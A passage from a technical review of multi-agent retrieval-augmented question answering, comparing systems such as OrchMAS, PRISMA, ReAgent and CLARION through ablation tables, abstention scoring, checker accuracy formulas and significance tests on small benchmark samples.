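Jia and colleagues also found that 21.24% of their system's answers contained a claim the evidence did not support, compared with 31.98% for MMOA-RAG, a rival with a similar three-way split but no critic. They measured this only on RAGTruth, a dataset about faithfulness to retrieved text, not on the two multi-hop datasets. They give no rate for their own system without the critic, so it is uncertain how much of the difference is due to the critic.

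### How much comes from searching more than once

All these systems change several things at once. In *Dissecting Agentic RAG*, Shaikh (2026) removes parts of a pipeline one at a time and tests the results on 5,000 HotpotQA questions with Qwen2.5-7B. The full pipeline breaks the question into sub-questions and searches for each in turn, up to five times. For each query, a rule picks keyword search, dense search (which compares meanings) or a hybrid of the two. A reranker then keeps the five best of twenty candidate passages. The model writes an answer after the last search.

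| Version | EM | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| One dense search, no sub-questions or reranker | 43.1 | 546 ms |
| Full pipeline | 53.2 | 5,642 ms |
| At most two searches | 52.9 | 5,628 ms |
| At most one search | 46.1 | 5,426 ms |
| No sub-questions | 51.9 | 2,546 ms |
| No reranker | 51.5 | 5,648 ms |
| Hybrid search every time | 55.0 | 5,688 ms |

Limiting the pipeline to one search lowered its score by 7.1 points, the largest loss from any single change. Shaikh concludes that most of the gain over the simple version comes from running the loop, and that two rounds are enough. But the one-search version still splits the question and searches only for the first sub-question, so it never looks for the rest of the evidence. On these mostly two-hop questions, one search for the whole question was nearly as useful as several searches. The version without sub-questions searches this way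 and scores 51.9, which is 8.8 points above the simple version. The full pipeline gains 10.1 points but takes more than twice as long.

The rule for choosing a search method hurt performance because it sent queries with names, dates or numbers to keyword search, and nearly every sub-question in HotpotQA contains a name. Using hybrid search for every query added 1.8 points.

Shaikh's experiment tests retrieval steps rather than roles. No agent has to withhold an answer, and the model does no work between searches. All the sub-questions are set before the first search, so a later query can't include a name from an earlier result. For the Greenaway question, such a pipeline would have to search for the birthplace of "the director" without knowing who he was. A researcher that reads each result before writing the next query might benefit more from extra steps, especially on the longer chains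 in MuSiQue.

### When the evidence is missing or in conflict

The assistant is usually told to answer only from the evidence it receives, but a correct answer doesn't prove that it did so. PRISM's answer generator has this instruction, yet on HotpotQA it matched the reference answer on about 43% of the questions for which at least one reference passage was missing. Nahid and Rafiei attribute such cases to partial or redundant evidence. GPT-4o may also have remembered some of the answers, which would raise the score but break the rule.

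An assistant that answers only from gathered evidence needs a permitted reply for when that evidence is insufficient. PRISM's prompt allows "Not Answerable", and DAC's training prompt allows "unknown". Neither prompt covers contradictory passages, and Park and colleagues list conflicting evidence among the conditions they have not yet tested. The OrchMAS template covers conflicting evidence, but the assistant must still give an answer in the benchmark runs.

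A simple instruction to abstain can work well, but it also prevents some useful answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such an instruction on 50 items. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no unsupported answers but abstained on 10% of answerable items. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still answered some questions despite conflicting evidence.

Most benchmarks give a system no reason to abstain when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains that if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a guess has some chance of scoring and abstaining has none, so abstaining is never the best strategy, however unsure the model is. Of the influential evaluations the paper reviews, only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. EM and F1 also give no credit for abstaining. *On the Fundamental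 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to rewards used in training. The argument also applies to OrchMAS, because its coordinator's answer reward is F1.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) gives one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. A system that is right with probability p can then expect

p − k(1 − p)

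from answering, which is better than abstaining only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). The paper sets k at 4, so a system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. With k at 0, which is ordinary accuracy, it should always guess.

Park and colleagues turned abstention off for DAC's main results, as Feng and colleagues did, but they also scored the forced answers separately. With Qwen3-8B, EM averaged 53.84% on questions the generator chose to answer and 10.94% on those where it would have abstained. On MuSiQue, the figures were 27.86% and 4.51%. Combined with the overall score of 22.3, these figures imply that the generator would have abstained on roughly 24% of MuSiQue questions. Forcing it to answer them raises EM by about one point but also produces wrong answers to about 23 of every 100 questions.

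Whether to force an answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. At the average rates, forced answers are better than abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.12 points. The answers the generator chose to give are worthwhile up to a penalty of about 1.17 points. Between these two values, it is best to let the generator abstain. Both thresholds are somewhat too low because EM counts some correct answers as wrong when their wording differs.

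The case study by Jia and colleagues shows how training can discourage an honest reply. The question is why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died, and the selected passages don't give a cause, so the generator replies "not mentioned". The reference answer is "stroke", so F1 is zero, and the critic assigns a high risk score that lowers the reward further. The reply was faithful to the evidence and the passages were at fault, but Jia and colleagues present this as the critic detecting a problematic output.

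A deployed pipeline can search again when the assistant abstains, as Park and colleagues suggest. For a benchmark that requires an answer, a developer can have the assistant return its best guess and separately flag insufficient evidence. This keeps the score comparable with other systems while still recording when the assistant found the evidence insufficient.

### What the output format costs

Role-separated prompts often restrict each agent to fixed fields, which makes the output easier for a program to read but can make the reasoning worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four structured formats, including JSON, on tests of mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a structured format, without enforcing it, lowered the average accuracy of six open-weight models by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Constrained decoding, in which software blocks any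 token that would break the format, usually lowered it slightly more. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when only asked for the format.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost to structured output by separating reasoning from formatting. The model either reasons freely and then reformats its answer in another call, or thinks before it writes the structured output. Their experiments directly support this form of role separation, though not on multi-hop questions. The closest task they tested is ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about which attributes belong to which entities, where asking for JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 8.3 points.

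In the OrchMAS templates, the researcher is most exposed to this problem because it must work out the chain of facts while filling in fields. The assistant is less exposed because it mainly copies or compares. Small models may be at greater risk. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid format can take up much of the capacity of a model with fewer than three billion parameters, and warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema". A program that checks only whether every field is present would accept such an output.

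However, some restrictions may help. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) distinguishes rules that fix only the format from rules that limit the possible answers or impose a useful pattern of reasoning. The researcher's template also requires entities before facts and facts before a conclusion, so results for plain JSON may overstate the template's harm.

An assistant limited to a short answer also loses the chance to reason in writing. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an EM of 52.6 on HotpotQA when it answered directly and 61.0 with chain-of-thought prompting. DAC's generator avoids this loss by reasoning first, for example to compare two dates or connect two facts, and then putting a short answer between markers. A program extracts that answer, so the user or the scorer sees only the answer.

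The wording of an answer can affect its exact match (EM) score more than the evidence does. Park and colleagues tested s3, a system that trains a searcher but leaves its answer generator unchanged. With Qwen2.5-7B, s3 averaged an EM of 14.0, against 39.6 for Search-R1. When a language model judged the same systems' answers by meaning, the averages were 48.9 for s3 and 49.0 for Search-R1. On HotpotQA, s3 scored slightly higher under the judge, at 55.6 to 54.3, although its EM was 21 points lower. An assistant that only shortens answers could therefore raise EM substantially without making the evidence more accurate.

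## Checking for ambiguity and contradiction

The assistant repeats any error in the evidence packet, so the clarifier has to find errors before the assistant answers. The clarifier should look for names shared by different entities, attributes assigned to the wrong entity, contradictions and missing hops, each of which needs a different check.

### What a clarifier should catch

A shared name can mislead a system even after it has identified the right person. *PRISMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a pipeline with its own checking agents, gives an example. The question asks in what year the man who wrote *The First Blast of the Trumpet Against the Monstruous Regiment of Women* died. The first hop correctly produced John Knox, the Scottish reformer. The search for the second hop returned passages about several men of that name, and the answering agent picked a philanthropist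 and replied 1790 instead of 1572, the year the reformer died. To catch this error, a clarifier has to compare the passage behind the answer with the description from the first hop, not only with the name.

Evidence can also give the wrong attribute of the right person. The actress Emma Watson was born in Paris but is British, so an assistant given only her birthplace may call her French. To catch this error, the clarifier has to compare the attribute in the evidence with the one in the question.

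Contradictions are easier to notice than ambiguities. In an example from *ReAgent* by Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), one source gives Sacramento's population as 508,000 and another as 1.5 million. The clarifier still has to decide which figure to keep, or whether both are right because the larger one includes the suburbs.

The clarifier checks for missing hops by looking for a statement that supports each step in the chain. Another question in *PRISMA* asks how many miles Nashville is from Mark Day's birthplace in Tennessee. The system found the birthplace, Clarksville, but no passage that gave the distance.

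A false statement can pass all four checks. If a researcher working from memory invents a director and his birthplace, the name may be unique, the attribute may fit the question, and the chain may be complete and consistent. Only information outside the packet can expose the error.

### Ambiguity that an early choice hides

A clarifier that settles every name as soon as it appears may miss a later ambiguity. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the best-selling pickup sold by the company that makes the "Mustang". Ford makes a car called the Mustang and Fender makes a guitar with the same name. A guitar pickup is the magnetic part that turns the strings' vibration into a signal. Most readers think of the car, so they take "pickup" to mean a truck and answer with Ford's F-Series. "Pickup" becomes ambiguous only if the guitar is still a possible reading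 at the second hop.

MARCH is a benchmark of 2,209 ambiguous multi-hop questions. It covers three types of ambiguity: a name or word with several meanings, a sentence with several grammatical readings, and a condition that is too specific. A question about the highest mountain in Europe is of the last type, because the mountain may be Mont Blanc or Mount Elbrus depending on where Europe ends.

Park, Baek and colleagues built the benchmark from MuSiQue in four steps:

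1. Four language models judged whether each question was ambiguous, and a question went forward only if all four agreed on the type.
2. GPT-4.1 rewrote the question so that each version had only one reading.
3. A program searched Wikipedia for each version, and GPT-4.1 wrote a short answer if the passages supported one.
4. The builders discarded questions whose two readings had the same answer, then kept only those that three other models judged to be sound in every field.

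After the second step, 38% of MuSiQue's questions counted as ambiguous because of a name or word. Each MuSiQue question has a single intended answer, so a clarifier that pursues every plausible ambiguity will often question wording that the writers did not see as ambiguous. Many of these ambiguities are harmless. For example, two readings of one question defined Antarctica's border differently, but both led to 60° S.

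Five annotators checked 60 of the final questions and found about 90% of them valid in every field. Park, Baek and colleagues report two values for how well the annotators agreed on whether a question was ambiguous: 0.92 in the main text and 0.59 in the appendix, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nearly every judgement was "yes", which makes this statistic unreliable. A more important limit is that the benchmark includes only ambiguity that four models could recognise when asked about it.

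Their own method, CLARION, checks for ambiguity before searching. A planning agent decides whether the question is ambiguous, names the type of ambiguity and writes a clarified question for each reading. An acting agent then gathers evidence for each reading and combines the results in one answer. It can return to planning if it finds no evidence for a reading or if the hops don't connect. The tests compare CLARION mainly with ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching but usually follows one reading. The scores below are the percentages of reference answers that appeared in each system's response.

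| Method | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.0 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| One search, then an answer | 25.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| ReAct | 21.0 | 21.3 | 23.2 |
| CLARION | 38.7 | 29.1 | 31.5 |
| CLARION without clarified questions | 25.1 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| CLARION without clarified questions or detection | 22.9 | 23.8 | 24.5 |

Two people with web access scored 73.0 on a sample of 60 questions. Each question has two reference answers, so a system that always gives one reading can't score above 50.

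Detecting ambiguity by itself raised the score by about two points with Qwen, barely changed it with Gemini and lowered it slightly with DeepSeek. Nearly all the gain came from writing out each interpretation and searching for it separately. This counts against the OrchMAS clarifier, whose template has a field for ambiguities but then asks for one set of resolved evidence. However, the result doesn't show that separate agents are needed, since a single prompt could also ask for the possible interpretations first.

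CLARION has an advantage on this benchmark because its planner looks for the same three types of ambiguity used to build the questions. It is also slower than ReAct, taking 9.0 seconds per question with Qwen compared with 3.8. CLARION doesn't lead on every measure. On word overlap with the reference answer for each reading, a single search with Gemini scored 28.6 and CLARION 26.3. On ordinary MuSiQue questions, CLARION averaged an EM of 17.1 compared with 13.5 for ReAct, so considering several readings didn't hurt its performance there.

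Two reference answers may be too few. One question asks who won the IndyCar race in Arizona's largest city. CLARION answered with Mario Andretti's 1993 win in Phoenix and scored zero, because the references list only Álex Palou and Hélio Castroneves. The race has been held many times, so the user would have to specify a year. In a deployed pipeline, asking the user is often the best way to resolve an ambiguity, but an assistant that must return one short answer can't ask.

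### PRISMA: sending a fault back to its source

The pipeline in *PRISMA* checks its evidence twice for every sub-question. Before the answering agent, called the solver, runs, the Context Inspector reads the sub-question and the retrieved passages and chooses one of three verdicts. If the sub-question is faulty, the planner rewrites it. If evidence is missing, the system searches again, up to three times. Otherwise the solver answers and cites its passages.

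The Reasoning Inspector then compares the answer with those passages. It checks that the passages describe the right entity and that the answer is the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. If it finds a fault, the system searches again or returns the criticism to the solver, then compares the old and new answers and chooses one.

The Context Inspector is told to avoid excessive searching and flag only clear faults, whereas the Reasoning Inspector is told not to approve an answer when unsure. In the John Knox run, the Context Inspector rightly approved the passages, because two of them gave 1572 as the year of the reformer's death. The Reasoning Inspector found that 1790 belonged to another man and pointed to those two passages. The system then searched again with the book's title in the query, and the solver corrected its answer. On the Nashville question, five further searches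 failed to find the distance, so the system replied that it was not in the documents.

The inspector gets more direct training in checking than the OrchMAS clarifier, whose work affects training only through the final answer. Qwen3-Max, a larger model, labels the faults in recorded runs, and the inspector earns most of its reward for matching these labels. The planner and solver don't change during this stage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues keep only runs that ended in a correct answer, so the inspector doesn't learn from runs that ended in a wrong answer despite the larger model's checks.

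They tested the parts on 500 questions from MuSiQue, with a four-billion-parameter model in every role and 21 million Wikipedia passages to search:

| Version | EM |
|---|---|
| Full system | 30.6 |
| Inspector without its special training | 25.4 |
| No Context Inspector | 24.6 |
| No Reasoning Inspector | 23.4 |
| Neither inspector | 22.4 |

By this measure, inspection adds 8.2 points. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues also compared the solver's answers before and after the repairs in the main run, and EM rose only from 28.4 to 30.6. The repairs corrected 13 answers and made 2 correct ones wrong. That imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, so the checks did help, but by much less than 8.2 points. The gap may arise because inspecting an early hop improves the evidence for later ones, so the solver's last answer has already benefited before it is inspected.

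The inspectors are also poor at telling good runs from bad ones. They flagged at least one fault in 90% of the questions the system got wrong, but they also intervened in 67% of those it got right. If flags and interventions were counted the same way, about 75% of flagged questions were answered wrongly, compared with 69% of all questions. Some interventions in successful runs were useful repairs, but a flag alone is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

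### ReAgent: withdrawing statements that conflict

ReAgent reacts to contradictions by returning to an earlier state. One agent splits the question, another retrieves evidence, and a verifier compares each new statement with those the system has already accepted. If two of them conflict, the verifier goes back to a point saved before the conflict and discards what it has added since, which Zhao, Gao and colleagues call local backtracking. In global backtracking, used when a conflict involves several agents, a supervisor looks for the smallest set of statements that can't all be true and returns every agent to a common earlier point.

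ReAgent's best example is a question about the fight song of the University of Kansas. One search returned "I'm a Jayhawk" and another returned "Kansas Song". A rival system with three agents took a majority vote and chose the better-known "I'm a Jayhawk". ReAgent treated the two titles as a conflict, returned to the search results and chose "Kansas Song" because a source described it as the official one. The question doesn't contain the word "official", so ReAgent had to add that condition to choose between the songs.

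The Sacramento example is weaker evidence. The verifier's prompt includes the same two population figures and an instruction to discard the larger one. Both figures are also far below the population of Los Angeles, so the conflict could not have changed the answer.

The ablation used HotpotQA questions and two models. The scores are EM:

| Version | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 38.1 | 35.2 |
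| Global only | 42.7 | 37.2 |
| Local only | 59.7 | 50.5 |
| Both | 63.0 | 55.2 |

The apparent 25-point gain with GPT-4o is probably not due to backtracking alone. Both scores in the top row match those that Zhao, Gao and colleagues report elsewhere for the plain models. If the top row shows plain models, the comparison also includes the effects of retrieval and of splitting the question. The same study found that using three sub-questions instead of one raised EM by 16 points with GPT-4o. The gain from global backtracking is a safer estimate, at 3.3 and 4.7 points over versions that already had local backtracking. KAG, another system built on GPT-4o, scored 60.3 on the same dataset, only 2.7 points below ReAgent.

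PRISMA and ReAgent used different models and searched very different collections, so their scores aren't comparable. Their designs differ most in what starts a repair. ReAgent starts one only when two statements conflict, so a false statement that nothing contradicts stays in the evidence. PRISMA can reject a single answer if the cited passages don't support it, so its check is a better basis for a clarifier in a pipeline with documents.

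### When a model checks its own work

Neither design solves the problem of a clarifier that has only the researcher's own memory to check against. Such a clarifier can catch slips the model wouldn't repeat, but not errors the model makes consistently.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for this objection. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, without outside information. GPT-4 answered 49 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly from memory, 49 after one round of review and 43 after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 26 to 25 after the first round and stayed at 25 after the second. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared on larger sets of mathematics and common-sense questions.

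When the researchers used the reference answers to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, GPT-4 reached 59, because it could no longer replace correct answers with wrong ones. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction with this kind of help, which a deployed system doesn't have. Even so, GPT-4 corrected only 10 of its 51 wrong answers, and some of those may have been lucky second guesses. The help could signal that an answer was wrong, but it couldn't supply facts the model lacked.

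The wording of the review prompt also mattered. Llama 2 scored 62.0 on mathematics problems before review. A prompt to report "any serious problems you find" lowered the score to 43.5 after one round, while a plainer request to verify the answer lowered it only to 58.0. A clarifier whose instructions stress finding faults may therefore invent them. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that some reported gains came from review prompts with better instructions than the original prompt. Moving those instructions into the original prompt worked better than reviewing the answer.

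Tyen and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in their title, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, which is cited in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). This favours a checker that identifies the exact faulty hop, as PRISMA's does, over one that only asks for another attempt. But a model told that a birthplace is wrong still needs to know the right one, whereas it can redo a faulty calculation from the numbers it already has.

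Later studies report more favorable results. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) concludes that review helps if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, is zero. Its tests covered four models and six datasets, without error bars. Zero temperature can't be enough, since Huang, Chen and colleagues also used it for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 and still saw losses. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), even models with no special training for reasoning often recovered from errors the experimenters inserted into their reasoning.

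An inserted error is probably easier for a model to detect than a false fact it generated itself, because the model may have learned the right answer. The 2025 result therefore suggests that newer models can catch errors in a reasoning chain, but it doesn't show that they can detect their own false facts. These studies also predate the models of 2026, which may do better.

A developer can make the check more independent by asking for the fact again in a fresh call that doesn't include the researcher's answer. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the model may still have made the same error twice, so checking against a different model or a document is more reliable.

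### How accurate a checker has to be

A checker can repair wrong answers but also spoil right ones. Let a be the share of chains that are right before the check, d the share of wrong chains that the checker finds, r the share of those that it repairs, and s the share of right chains that it spoils. The accuracy afterwards is

a + (1 − a) × d × r − a × s

For an illustrative example, take two hops that are each right 90% of the time, so that 81% of chains are right. Suppose the checker finds half of the wrong chains, repairs 60% of those and spoils 5% of the right ones. The result is

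0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.8265

The repairs add 5.7 points and the spoiled answers subtract 4.05, so a checker that finds half the errors raises accuracy by only 1.65 points, to 82.65%. The check breaks even when it spoils about 7% of the correct chains, and above that rate it lowers accuracy.

As a system becomes more accurate, the checker can spoil a smaller share of its right answers before it does more harm than good. With the same rates of finding and repairing errors, that limit is 1.6% for a system that is right 95% of the time and about 16% for a four-hop chain in which each hop is right 90% of the time. Checks are therefore more likely to help on long chains, and a checker that improved a weak model's accuracy may reduce a stronger model's.

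Liu, Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent formula and report counts for a real checker. The system corrected 13 of the 358 answers that were wrong before the repairs, or 3.6%, far below the 30% assumed in the example. It spoiled 2 of the 142 right answers, or 1.4%. The gain depended on spoiling so few, since spoiling 13 would have cancelled it.

### When to call the checker

A pipeline can run its checker on every question or only when something looks ambiguous. PRISMA inspects every sub-question that it can't answer from its store of earlier results. CLARION skips the clarified questions if its planner detects no ambiguity. The OrchMAS coordinator can also skip the clarifier. Selective checking saves calls and gives the checker fewer chances to change right answers to wrong ones, but it works well only if the questions that look ambiguous are the ones likely to produce errors.

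In the same example, accuracy depends on which chains the coordinator sends to the checker. If it sends 40% of the wrong chains and 20% of the right ones, accuracy rises to 82.47%, nearly as high as with constant checking, and the checker runs on about a quarter of the questions. If it sends 20% of each, accuracy reaches only 81.33%. If it sends 10% of the wrong chains and 20% of the right ones, accuracy falls to 80.76%, below the score with no checker.

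That last case is plausible because false evidence stated confidently looks unambiguous. A coordinator that looks for visible ambiguity might check a true statement that someone was born in Newport, but accept an invented birthplace with a county and country.

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) advises against turning agents on or off according to how hard a question seems. The system analyses public datasets, and one of its agents clarifies vague terms, for example by replacing "adults" with people aged 18 and over. A language model compared reports written with and without that agent on 50 questions. The full system won 81–87% of the comparisons at every level of difficulty, so easy questions benefited about as much as hard ones. The benefit varied more between models. The full system won 98% of comparisons on factual consistency with GPT-OSS-120B, the executor in OrchMAS, but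 61% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These were not multi-hop questions, and Montazeri and colleagues inferred their advice from the steady win rates without testing a selective system. They also recommend trying each agent on 20 to 50 representative questions with the model that will run it, which is easier advice to apply. For a clarifier, the trial should include questions that the researcher answered confidently but wrongly, and should count how many right answers the clarifier changes to wrong ones.

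## What the original benchmark results show

Feng and colleagues did not test the clarifier on its own. They scored OrchMAS as a whole and then removed parts of it. On all three multi-hop datasets, the full system scored higher than every baseline in the paper:

| Dataset | OrchMAS, F1 / EM | Best baseline F1 | Best baseline EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 67.25 / 60.42 | 50.89 (GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought) | 43.75 (GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought) |
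| HotpotQA | 61.99 / 53.13 | 47.13 (GEPA, which rewrites prompts automatically) | 40.63 (GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought) |
| MuSiQue | 33.33 / 21.88 | 26.33 (GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought) | 17.71 (GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought) |

OrchMAS also had the highest scores on mathematics, single-hop questions and summaries.

Better answer wording alone probably doesn't explain OrchMAS's lead. A system that only learned to trim its answers to the expected form would gain more in EM than in F1, because nearly matching answers already get credit under F1. OrchMAS gained 16.67 points in EM and 16.36 in F1 over GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and it gained more in F1 than in EM on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

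On 2WikiMultiHopQA, two of the weaker baselines have an F1 lower than their EM. Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on example answers has an EM of 41.67 and an F1 of 38.91, and the same model trained by reinforcement learning has 35.42 and 34.02. The scores in each pair can't both be right if they cover the same questions and use the same normalisation, because every exact match has an F1 of 1. Neither baseline is the strongest, so these errors don't affect the lead in the table.

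### How many questions the scores rest on

Each dataset appears to have had only 96 test questions. This is inferred from the 117 EM scores for question answering and mathematics in the paper's tables. Apart from small rounding differences, all are multiples of 1/96 except OrchMAS's own score on DAPO, a set of difficult mathematics problems. For example, 60.42% is 58 out of 96 and 43.75% is 42 out of 96. The same check gives the right answer for *Prompt-R1*, the earlier system without roles. Its EM scores are multiples of 1/128, and Liu and colleagues state that they tested it on 128 questions per dataset. The 96 results could also come from 32 questions answered three times each, which would make the evidence weaker.

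With so few questions, luck can produce a large difference. A common way to allow for this is to divide the difference between two scores by its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers for the two systems, p is the share for both together, and n is the number of questions each system answered. If the systems were equally good, z would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. For OrchMAS and GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought, the results are:

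| Dataset | OrchMAS, correct of 96 | GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought, correct of 96 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 58 | 42 | 2.3 |
| HotpotQA | 51 | 39 | 1.7 |
| MuSiQue | 21 | 17 | 0.7 |

The lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 31 points. The lead on HotpotQA is less certain, and the four extra correct answers on MuSiQue could easily be due to chance.

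This calculation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends alternatives such as Bayesian intervals. A simple Bayesian calculation, which treats every possible accuracy as equally likely beforehand, leads to similar conclusions here. The probability that OrchMAS is more accurate is about 99% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 96% on HotpotQA and 76% on MuSiQue.

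If both systems answered the same questions, a paired test could be more sensitive, because it counts only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. The tables don't include the individual answers this test needs, but on MuSiQue even the best case for OrchMAS would leave doubt. In that case, OrchMAS answered correctly all 17 questions that the baseline got right, plus four more. If the systems were equally accurate, all four differences would favour the same system one time in eight by chance.

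Across the three datasets, OrchMAS answered 130 of 288 questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought answered 98. The difference has a z-score of about 2.7, which is good evidence that the whole trained system is better than the strongest baseline in the paper.

### What the baselines leave out

The baselines can't show where that advantage comes from, because they all run on Qwen3-4B or GPT-4o-mini, while OrchMAS sends its requests to GPT-OSS-120B. The table has no row for GPT-OSS-120B answering the questions alone. If GPT-OSS-120B has more knowledge of directors and birthplaces than GPT-4o-mini, or reasons better about them, OrchMAS could outscore the baselines even if its roles didn't help.

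The choice of large model seems to affect the mathematics scores a great deal. On DAPO's difficult mathematics problems, *Prompt-R1* reached an EM of 26.56 with GPT-4o-mini as the larger model, compared with 56.64 for OrchMAS. Roles may account for part of that difference, but a stronger model is a more obvious explanation.

Other papers give some idea of what a single model can do from memory on the multi-hop questions. *Question-Adaptive Graph Learning for Multi-hop Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, without documents. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in the same way. The scores are EM:

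| System | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrchMAS | 60.42 | 53.13 | 21.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 36.37 | 36.42 | 17.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, tested by Feng and colleagues | 33.33 | 32.29 | 14.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, tested by Liu and colleagues | 33.59 | 33.59 | 14.06 |

The Llama scores count slightly in favour of OrchMAS because they show that a fairly large model doesn't automatically get 60% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions right. But GPT-OSS-120B is newer than Llama and trained to reason at length before it answers, so Llama's scores are a poor substitute for the missing row.

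These comparisons across papers are rough because the questions and prompts may differ, although GPT-4o-mini scored similarly in its two tests. Measuring how much the rest of the system adds would require running GPT-OSS-120B alone on the same 96 questions, with the same answer format.

Feng and colleagues also trained the coordinator on questions from the same three datasets, whereas GPT-4o-mini had no such training. Training alone can produce a large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on example answers raised its EM from 26.04 to 41.67, a gain almost as large as OrchMAS's lead over its strongest baseline. Liu and colleagues found a similar increase, from 28.13 to 41.41. A four-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have learned that many new facts about obscure directors from the training questions. It may instead have learned the expected form of answers and which answers are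 common.

However, familiarity with the datasets can't explain all of the results. The same fine-tuning added only two points on HotpotQA. OrchMAS also led on TriviaQA, which it wasn't trained on, with an EM of 77.08 against 67.71 for GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought.

The paper groups OPRO, TextGrad and GEPA under the heading "MAS" (multi-agent systems), but Liu and colleagues describe them as automatic prompt optimisation. In OPRO, a model proposes new prompts and tests them. TextGrad revises prompts using written criticism. GEPA changes prompts step by step and keeps the candidates that do best on different examples. All three search for a better prompt rather than divide the work of answering among a researcher, a clarifier and an assistant.

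The three optimisers were also weak baselines in these tests. Two of them lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 33.33 with an ordinary prompt to 26.04 with OPRO and 17.71 with TextGrad. Asking the same model to reason step by step gave a higher EM than any of the optimisers on all three multi-hop datasets.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that OrchMAS surpasses "existing MAS LLM systems". The table can't support this because it includes no other multi-agent system, such as debate between agents or a fixed pipeline of roles. It also omits self-consistency. The results therefore can't show whether a developer with the same models should choose role separation over one of these methods.

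The most informative missing baseline is *Prompt-R1*, because it has no roles. With GPT-4o-mini as the large model, its EM scores were lower than OrchMAS's by 12.0 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8.6 on HotpotQA and 3.1 on MuSiQue. With 96 questions in one paper and 128 in the other, the z values are about 1.8, 1.3 and 0.6, so none of the three differences is clearly more than chance. OrchMAS had a larger executor as well as roles, and the two together produced only a modest improvement over the earlier Prompt-R1.

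### What happened without the roles

One of the tests that remove a single component seems to isolate the roles. Another removes what Feng and colleagues call the environment. In *Prompt-R1*, the environment is the large model itself, and the word probably has the same meaning here. The last row shows Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning to answer by itself. The scores are EM:

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | PopQA | TriviaQA |
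|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OrchMAS | 60.42 | 53.13 | 21.88 | 34.38 | 77.08 |
| No agent roles | 50.00 | 25.00 | 4.17 | 12.50 | 53.13 |
| No repeated turns | 37.50 | 44.79 | 5.21 | 35.42 | 78.13 |
| No environment | 43.75 | 28.13 | 6.25 | 15.63 | 53.13 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B alone | 35.42 | 23.96 | 9.38 | 10.41 | 51.04 |

At face value, removing the roles lowers the score by 28 points on HotpotQA and nearly 18 on MuSiQue, both far more than chance would produce. The drop is much smaller on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the dataset Feng and colleagues use to explain why the roles help. There, the full system got 58 questions right and the version without roles got 48, a difference that could be due to chance (z of about 1.5).

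The larger losses are suspicious because the version without roles scored so close to the trained Qwen3-4B alone. It answered 24 HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 23 for Qwen3-4B, and was ahead by two questions each on PopQA and TriviaQA. A coordinator that could still consult GPT-OSS-120B should have had access to many more facts than Qwen3-4B alone, whether or not its requests included the word "researcher".

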